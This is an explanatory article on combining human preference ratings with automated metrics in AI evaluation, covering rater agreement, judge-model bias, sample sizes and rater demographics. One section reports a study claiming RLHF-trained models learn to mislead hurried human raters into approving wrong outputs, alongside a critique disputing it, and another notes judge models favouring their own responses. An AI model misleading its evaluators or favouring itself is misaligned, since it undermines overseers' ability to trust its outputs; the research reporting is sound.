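# Combining human preference ratings with automated metrics in AI evaluation, and recording who judged and how the results were aggregated

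## What are human preference ratings and automated metrics, and why use both?

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does what people want from it. For systems that answer questions, write text or edit code, the evidence comes from human preference ratings and automated metrics. A *preference rating* is a person's statement of which output they prefer, or how good one output is, after reading or using the outputs. That person is called a *rater*, and may be a paid crowdworker, a specialist or an ordinary user. An *automated metric* is any score that a computer produces without a person judging the output. When an evaluation uses both, its result depends on who the raters were, which metric the organisers chose, and what rule combined many separate judgements into one number.

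### Forms of human rating

The simplest judgment to ask of a rater is a *pairwise vote*, in which the rater picks the better of two outputs for the same request or calls a tie. Arena (2026), a company whose website lets the public compare AI models side by side, has gathered over 82 million votes. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from real professional work, uses head-to-head comparison by experts as its main measure. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the expert sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. The model gets a win, a tie or a loss.

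A *scale score* grades one output on its own. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses a typical dataset of such scores, SummEval. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of its 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

A *ranking* orders several outputs from best to worst. Ranking four summaries gives six pairwise comparisons (4 × 3 / 2), but it does not show how much better each summary is than the next.

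Raters can also *approve or disapprove* of each output. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and either accepted each one or requested changes. This kind of rating shows whether an output is acceptable, which a pairwise vote can't do because it picks a winner even when both outputs are bad.

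No single form of human rating dominates. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on long-form text generation from computational linguistics conferences. Binary judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, scales with verbal anchors such as "poor" and "excellent" in 22%, purely numeric scales in 21% and rankings in 3%. A paper can use more than one form.

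### Families of automated metric

An *executable test* runs the output and checks what happens. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in METR's study, takes real programming problems from open-source projects and counts an AI's code change as a success if it passes the project's tests for that problem. Such tests can be too lenient or too strict. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests can also fail good code, because programmers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

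*Comparison with a reference answer* scores an output against a good answer that somebody wrote beforehand. Exact match checks whether the two are identical. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that are still very common, count shared words and phrases, which can favour a wrong output over a right one. If the reference is "The council delayed the vote until Friday", the wrong output "The council delayed the vote until Monday" shares six of its seven words, but the correct output "Councillors put off voting to the end of the week" shares only "the". Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare meaning instead, but researchers have been slow to drop the old ones. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found BLEU in 81.5% of machine translation papers published between 2020 and 2025.

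A *judge model* is a language model prompted to grade an output, pick the better of two, or write a critique. Narayanan's prompt contains the criteria, the article and the summary, and asks for a single digit from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a score of 4.4.

A *reward model* learns from past preference ratings, each a pair of outputs with one marked as the raters' choice. It then gives any new output a score that should be higher the more people would like it. Given two replies to a customer's complaint, it might assign 1.8 to the helpful one and 0.3 to the curt one. Preference labels do not always come from people. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) notes that in Longform RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, most of the labels treated as correct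 came from a judge model and not from experts. A reward model's score on that benchmark therefore partly measures its agreement with the judge model.

Some metrics fit more than one family. Annotators who sorted metrics by type for Yang and colleagues sometimes disagreed on whether a trained scoring model counted as a judge model.

### Random error and systematic bias

Every evaluator, human or machine, makes mistakes, and two kinds of mistake behave very differently as the data grow. Suppose each rating equals the quality the evaluation is after, plus a constant bias *b*, plus random error with standard deviation *σ*. The average of *n* independent ratings then has a mean squared error of

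b² + σ²/n

More ratings shrink σ²/n and do nothing to b².

Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of tasks, and a judge model passes 95% of the good outputs but also 30% of the bad ones. The measured success rate will average 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 69%, which is nine points too high. Judging more tasks reduces the standard error from 4.6 percentage points on 100 tasks to under half a point on 10,000, but it doesn't remove the nine-point bias. *The RAT* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for evaluating systems that look up documents before answering, reports a real case. Its judge model, gpt-4o-mini, overstated success rates because it passed many outputs it should have failed, and large volumes of its labels could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

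Bias can also favour particular systems, which distorts a ranking more than general leniency does. Arena (2026) reports that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Suppose people would split 100 comparisons between two equally good systems 50 to 50. A judge that gets 20 comparisons wrong at random will still come out near 50 to 50, but a judge that gets only 10 wrong, always in favour of the same system, will produce a 60 to 40 split. The second judge gives the worse ranking despite making half as many errors. This may partly explain why Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that a judge model's accuracy at picking the better output does not always match its usefulness for ranking whole systems.

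Human judgments are noisy as well. METR also showed its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

### Measuring agreement

The usual check on raters is whether they agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who choose at random will often coincide. An *agreement coefficient* removes the part that chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two raters and a fixed set of categories:

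κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall habits but chose independently of the other. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of outputs, A against B:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 15 | 25 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 25 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so pₒ = 0.70. Each rater chooses A 60 times and B 40 times, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both choose B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which gives pₑ = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on classifying cells in tumours, repeats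 the common convention that 0.6 or more is substantial agreement.

Kappa also depends on how lopsided the choices are. If the raters had both chosen A on 65 pairs and both chosen B on 5, with their 30 disagreements again split evenly, raw agreement would still be 0.70. But each rater would now choose A 80% of the time, so chance agreement would rise to 0.68 and kappa would fall to about 0.06. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

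Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to ordered scales, where 1 versus 5 counts as a bigger disagreement than 4 versus 5. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On SummEval, as Narayanan recounts, alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores.

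An alpha of 0.49 looks poor, but averaging repairs a good deal of it. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores (how well they correlate with another such rater's), then the average of *k* raters has reliability

Rₖ = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

Narayanan estimates R₁ at 0.49 for the crowdworkers' coherence scores, and averaging five raters raises the reliability to 0.83. Averaging three experts gives 0.79. Both panels' averages are therefore quite stable, but they are almost uncorrelated with each other, with correlations of 0.04 for coherence and between 0.01 and 0.07 for the other three dimensions. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, while the experts' scores did differ between systems.

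So agreement coefficients detect random error but miss any bias that the raters share. Hiring fifty crowdworkers per summary would have given a more precise measurement of something other than what the experts were measuring. Narayanan concludes that the panels are not interchangeable, but does not conclude that the experts were right. The two groups also followed different procedures, so expertise alone may not explain the gap.

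### Why evaluators want both

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the cost of measuring a success rate with human labels alone as the price per label times θ(1 − θ)/τ², where θ is the success rate and τ is the acceptable standard error. For a system that succeeds half the time, a standard error of two percentage points takes 625 labels, and one point takes 2,500. At five dollars a label, those 2,500 labels would cost $12,500 for a single system on a single question.

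Budgets of this kind limit what evaluations can cover. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes an evaluation in which systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence of an answer. For each citation, a rater had to read the sentence and a passage of typically 500 to 1,000 characters, then decide whether the passage supported the sentence. The organisers could not afford to check every cited passage, so raters looked only at the first one for each sentence. Collecting human votes also takes time, so Arena (2026) now publishes automatic ratings for models while it waits for enough votes.

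Human ratings usually capture the judgement the evaluation is about. If the question is whether a maintainer would accept a piece of code, a maintainer's decision answers it, and a passing test is a proxy. Factual accuracy is one exception, because there the human vote is the proxy. Checking facts by hand is laborious, and Arena concedes that its users' votes may not always reflect whether a response is true. When Arena ran automated fact-checks on over two million claims from real conversations, models' factuality scores correlated only weakly with their popularity.

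A cheap metric is not always worth using. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) consider the choice between a cheap, biased rater and a costly, accurate one, and work out when the cheap one stops helping. In their scheme, this happens once its mean squared error against the human ratings exceeds c/(c + g) times the variance of those ratings, where *c* is the cost of a human rating and *g* is the cost of an automated one. Suppose the ratings are pass or fail, half the outputs pass, and a human rating costs 100 times as much as an automated one. The variance is then 0.25 and the threshold is about 0.2475. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the mean squared error is the share of items on which the judge model disagrees with the human ratings, so a judge that disagrees on more than about one item in four saves nothing here, however cheap it is.

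### The shift in practice

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract data from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers using judge models rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. After adjusting for year, task and conference, papers with a judge model were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation too, so simple replacement does not explain these trends well. However, only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge model against human judgments.

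Mei and colleagues studied a narrower practice, in which judge models and raters assess the same dimensions, such as fluency, of the same kind of output. Among long-form generation papers with human evaluation at EMNLP, a large annual conference on language processing, 4% did this in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The share rose over the whole period, as Mei and colleagues say, but they do not explain the steep fall after 2024. The figures also come from a language model's reading of the papers, which matched human readers on this question only 76% of the time. The 24% error rate is larger than the drop from 2024 to 2025 and nearly as large as the jump before it, so the figures support little beyond the conclusion that the practice has become more common since 2023.

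### Three ways to combine them

Evaluators can *correct* automated scores with human ratings, *merge* the two into one score, or *divide* the judgements between people and machines. To correct, they run the metric on every item and have people rate a random subset. If a judge model gives a 69% success rate overall but scores nine points too high on the subset, the corrected estimate is 60%. To merge, they give each signal a weight. Arena's factuality leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength that predicts how often it wins, to human votes and automated fact-checks together, with a default weight of 25% on the fact-checks. To divide, they assign judgements by item or by criterion. Angelopoulos and colleagues request human ratings more often for items where the automated rating is likely to be wrong, while Yang and colleagues advise keeping human experts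 for qualities such as usefulness, on which judge models' ratings match people's poorly.

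## How reliable are human preference ratings?

An evaluation that relies on human ratings inherits their errors. Raters disagree with each other, contradict themselves and sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

### How often raters agree with each other

Agreement is highest on narrow questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six raters working in pairs decided whether a model's reply contained a particular violation from a rubric. The pairs gave the same yes-or-no answer on 88.9% of 90 replies, a kappa of 0.76. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine raters score 300 replies and reports an average correlation of 0.967 between two raters' scores.

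Reliability is much lower for overall preference. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked people to score pairs of written replies to 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 100, with about nine raters per reply. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23. They also cite earlier studies of pairwise choices, in which two raters agreed 73–77% of the time on summaries, 63% on the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies, and 60% on music. If both options are equally popular, raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 63% agreement is a kappa of only 0.26.

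Labelling text can be just as hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 labelling studies. Reliability between people averaged 0.61 in the more reliable half and 0.28 in the other half.

Some disagreement between raters is mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave identical verdicts 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other chose one idea.

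### How often raters agree with themselves

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models.

That 68% is what one would expect from raters who have a fixed preference but depart from it at random 20% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree with each other 68% of the time, so agreement of 60–70% between raters does not by itself show that they want different things. The sample is small, though, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

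*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored replies from 1 to 100 during live conversations, it found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 36% of 673 cases, although those prompts were less alike.

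A less demanding test is whether a rater's choices are consistent with each other. The five evaluators in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compared replies to harmful claims, and 83–89% of each evaluator's choices matched the ranking built from those same choices. These percentages probably overstate the evaluators' consistency. Each reply appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average, so the ranking would match many of the choices even if the evaluator had chosen at random.

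### Why raters disagree

A low agreement coefficient can mean that raters were careless, that the instructions were unclear, or that people want different things. Mei and colleagues warn that the coefficient mixes these together. The remedies differ, so an evaluator needs more evidence, and repeat ratings and written reasons supply some of it:

| Pattern in the ratings | Likely cause | Sensible response |
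|---|---|---|
| A rater changes their answer on an identical item | Carelessness, or no real preference | Check attention, allow ties, give the rating less weight |
| A rater changes their answer when only the wording or order changes | A preference formed on the spot | Randomise the order, vary the wording |
| Raters are consistent, but their reasons show different readings of "helpful" | Unclear instructions | Define the criterion and collect new ratings |
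| Raters are consistent and read the criterion alike, but still disagree | A difference of values | Report the split |

Repeat ratings alone cannot distinguish the last two patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, and so will a rater who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases where a PRISM participant scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% involved no real preference, 32% a preference formed on the spot, and 9% confusion about the task. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. However, the classification depends partly on the content being rated. An unstable score for a greeting counts as having no preference, while one for a political answer usually counts as a preference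 formed on the spot. The percentages therefore reflect what people were rating as much as what they were thinking.

Raters' reasons and reading behaviour can also help explain why they disagree. If one rater prefers reply A because it is more accurate and another prefers B because it is more concise, they weigh the criteria differently. If both cite accuracy, at least one has probably misjudged the facts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded both reasons and reading patterns. Raters who gave the same reason tended to agree, though the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies, which suggests that they found the choice hard rather than that they were careless.

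Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The remaining raters are not necessarily more accurate, since someone who gives every prompt a score of 100 is perfectly consistent.

### Biases that raters share

Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer replies higher, and that the effect was stronger for text than for speech. This may not all be bias, since longer replies may contain more useful information.

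*Order.* In the same experiment, raters saw the replies one after the other and scored the second about 2.6 points higher out of 100. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no preference for either position. Since the effect varies between studies, randomising the order is safest.

Broukhim's participants each made 20 comparisons, and their ratings did not drift even though they worked faster as they went on. But 20 text comparisons took less than half an hour, so this is weak evidence that fatigue doesn't affect the ratings of people who work all day.

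In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, while another group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient), probably because facts take more work to check.

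Hosking and colleagues then gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. They checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

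*Errors that raters cannot detect.* Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for human approval, usually a reward model. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes each. The raters saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Training barely improved correctness, but raters approved many more of the wrong outputs:

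| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on passage questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

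A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll casts serious doubt on the explanation. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they say in a LessWrong post on the critique that their evidence is not comprehensive. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading to raters. Raters in a hurry still approved 30–47% of wrong outputs in the "before" column, which does not depend on that training.

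Arena's fact-checks from 2026 suggest that voters often encounter factual errors. Arena found that 13% of checkable claims in its text conversations were false. With about five claims per reply, that is roughly two false claims for every three replies.

### Style control

One response to length and formatting bias is to adjust for it in the ranking, which is known as style control. A Bradley–Terry model normally predicts votes from the strengths of the two systems, *s*. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two replies:

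log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = s_A − s_B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)

The formatting term might count headings, lists or bold text, often separately. The model estimates γ₁ and γ₂ by comparing votes where a system's reply was longer or more heavily formatted than its opponent's with votes where it was not. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which gives log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for 0.25 of that. The remaining 0.16 means A would win about 54% of votes if the replies were equally long.

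The objection is that good style is part of quality. A clear list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may be more complete. The regression detects only that such replies win more often, so it can penalise a system for writing well. Arena itself says rewarding style is not wrong, since chat systems must communicate effectively.

Style control is useful as a supplement to the unadjusted ranking, though not as a replacement, because it estimates which system people would prefer if the replies had similar length and formatting. Arena's deeper worry is that polished writing hides errors, and it now checks facts directly instead of treating style as a proxy for them. This seems the better remedy for false claims, because length and formatting terms do not detect errors or capture the assertive tone that misled Hosking's crowdworkers.

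### How many votes an evaluation needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for comparing two systems by pairwise votes. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes needed, not counting ties, is

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. A win rate of 60% needs about 263 votes, 56% needs 731, and 52% needs 6,575. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 Arena votes each, Lee found six with win rates within ten points of 50%, and the median difference among those six would take 506 votes to detect.

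Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. This is risky when the difference is small. A 56% win rate from 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the pilot gives little indication of whether the study needs a hundred votes or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and plan the study to detect it.

Few researchers plan their sample size this way. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and the median sample was 170. With one vote on each of 170 items, a study can reliably detect a preference only if the win rate is about 62% or higher. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), an exception, simulated its experiment beforehand and found that ranking 24 systems correctly with 90% probability would take 80 participants making 30 comparisons each.

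### More raters or more items?

Three is the most common number of raters in the papers Mei and colleagues read. Whether that is enough depends on what the ratings are for, but it is often too few for a dependable score on each item. A single-rater reliability of 0.24 rises to 0.49 with three raters, 0.74 with nine, and 0.80 with 13, by the averaging formula given earlier.

If the aim is an average over many items, extra raters per item are usually a poor use of money. With *N* items and *K* independent raters for each, the variance of the average is

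σ²_item / N + σ²_rater / (N × K)

where σ²_item is the variance between items and σ²_rater is the variance between raters on the same item. Suppose these are 1 and 3, which gives a single-rater reliability of 0.25, and the budget is 900 ratings. One rater on each of 900 items gives a variance of 0.0044. Three raters on 300 items give 0.0067, and nine raters on 100 items give 0.0133, three times as much. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) likewise found that spreading a budget across items beat concentrating it in all 15 budget settings tested, though its aim was to predict the opinions of whole panels.

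The choice of metric can reverse this advice. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between a model that answers exactly as the human population does and one whose answers are 30% noise. They looked for the smallest budget that could tell the two apart, and the number of raters per item that did so most clearly:

| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the full spread of labels |
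|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

A majority label is the same for a 6–4 split and a 9–1 split, so extra raters add little. A metric that compares the full distribution of ratings needs enough raters to measure that distribution. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

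These numbers cannot be applied directly to a real evaluation. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but could not represent what people post online. The simulation also treated each rating as if it came from a new person. In practice one rater judges many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters. When the same raters judged whole batches of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for majority-label accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Evaluators can make this correction only if the dataset identifies which ratings came from the same person.

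## Who are the raters, how are they paid, and does it change the results?

Most human ratings come from five groups: crowdworkers, contracted staff, domain experts, the researchers who run the study, and members of the public who use a free website. Each group judges some things well and others badly, so the choice of raters partly determines what an evaluation measures.

### The main pools

*Crowdworkers* do short tasks on online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers can select them by country, language or age. *Contracted staff* usually work for a company that supplies an AI developer, and stay long enough to learn detailed guidelines. *Domain experts* are lawyers, doctors, programmers and others who rate work in their own field. Researchers also rate outputs themselves, and sites such as Arena collect votes from visitors.

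| Pool | Judges well | Judges badly |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Clarity, tone, what ordinary readers like | Specialist claims, and facts that take longer to check than the task allows |
| Contracted staff | Compliance with a long rulebook | Whether the public would agree with the rulebook |
| Domain experts | Correctness and professional usefulness in their own field | How a lay reader would understand the output |
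| The researchers | Subtle criteria that they defined themselves | Their own system |
| Self-selected users | Whether a reply served the request they had just made | What people who never visit the site would prefer |

Even researchers who know the criteria well may not agree. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 people, some of whom co-wrote the paper, recorded how other papers describe their raters. They had refined the categories together in pilot rounds and long discussions, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.585. Researchers who rate their own system also have a conflict of interest. Hiding the system's name helps only partly, because they may recognise its output.

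### Safety ratings in DICES

Experts and lay raters can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited 123 US raters from a range of ages and ethnic groups, and each rater judged all 350 conversations against 16 questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question made the rating "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 36,400 ratings.

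In-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are probably closer to measuring compliance with company policy, while the crowd's labels measure what a mixed group of Americans finds unsafe. The majority rule increases the disagreement, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 remaining raters called unsafe still counts as safe.

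Removing poor raters also changed the panel's gender balance, because it took out 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed this dataset together with a larger companion set that had raters in India and the US. They looked for raters who answered unusually fast or slowly, repeated one answer, or disagreed with everyone else unusually often, and then checked the flagged raters by hand. The disagreement test can flag raters who sincerely hold a minority view as well as careless ones.

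Homan and colleagues analyzed about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. Their opening example is a conversation where a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Because the groups are small, the 34-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers picked this conversation to illustrate their argument.

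Across all the conversations, ethnicity alone made no clear difference to the ratings, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. The first estimate rests on few people, since the pool had only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. The age result is unusable as published because older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

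### Preferences across countries in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked whether people from different places prefer different models. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose the topics, though the instructions steered two conversations towards their values and two towards something controversial. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider.

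The ranking changed with the raters' location. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, and a third ranked four places lower among those in the US. But ranks also moved a good deal when the researchers drew 100 participants at random, so these regional shifts reflect both real differences in taste and chance. They also reflect differences in topic, because some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on everyday requests.

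Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the Arena data, and some open models did significantly better. Differences in the conversations could explain this, even if the raters' tastes were similar. Arena's visitors asked more about coding and practical tasks, whereas PRISM sought out disagreement and told models to keep replies to 50 words.

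In a further experiment, the researchers drew groups of raters, let each group pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the US population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. US participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

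### A leaderboard split by group: HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a leaderboard that reports rankings by raters' age, ethnicity and politics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the raters are. They recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US through Prolific. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. The study covered 28 models, and its overall ranking weights groups by their share of the census population.

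Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the US, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among raters aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older raters.

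Some of this movement must be chance. Each of the 22 demographic groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, so a model's win rate has a margin of error of seven to nine points. Petrova and colleagues reduce the noise by pooling data across groups, but many lower-ranked models remain too close to separate. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why age matters more than ethnicity and politics. Splitting raters into three age groups leaves more votes in each group than splitting them by ethnicity or party, so the rankings by age should be steadier.

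Small groups of raters are a lasting problem for this kind of leaderboard. By the time *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused the HUMAINE data, there were 174,000 votes on 33 models. Among the 15 models chosen for that analysis, one ethnic group had cast 14,266 votes and another only 1,392, or about 13 for each pair of models.

HUMAINE also showed a limit on what ordinary users can judge from a chat. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, but it seems likely that conversations about health, sport and cooking contained little that would have revealed a difference. Safety evaluations need conversations that raise safety issues, as in DICES.

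### How much background explains

Other evidence, however, suggests that demographics are of little use in predicting how any one person will rate. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten datasets of subjective ratings, such as whether a post is toxic, polite or ironic. Raters' background explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. In some datasets, including the one with the 10.6% figure, "background" covered attitudes and habits as well as demographics. Differences between the texts explained up to about 70%, and between a quarter and 70% remained unexplained. By contrast, the same kind of background information explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

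Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language using a statistical model that gives each rater a personal baseline. Without these baselines, a few harsh raters over 60 could make age appear to affect the ratings, especially in an offensiveness dataset with 13,036 ratings from only 262 people. An earlier analysis of that dataset had found demographic effects. With personal baselines, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any rater characteristic by itself, either in that dataset or in a hate speech dataset.

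Maurer and colleagues did find effects that depended on the text. Hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters'. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. In a third dataset, people's opinion of the particular comment, such as whether a site should remove it, predicted their rating better than demographics did. The method aggressively discards small and uncertain effects, so effects it didn't find may be weak rather than absent. When the researchers split the raters of the fourth dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

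Homan and colleagues found that adding demographics to their model raised the share of variation it explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%. This seems to support the same conclusion, but it doesn't settle the question, because the simpler model already had a separate baseline for each rater. Those baselines absorb most demographic differences between raters, whether or not the model includes demographics.

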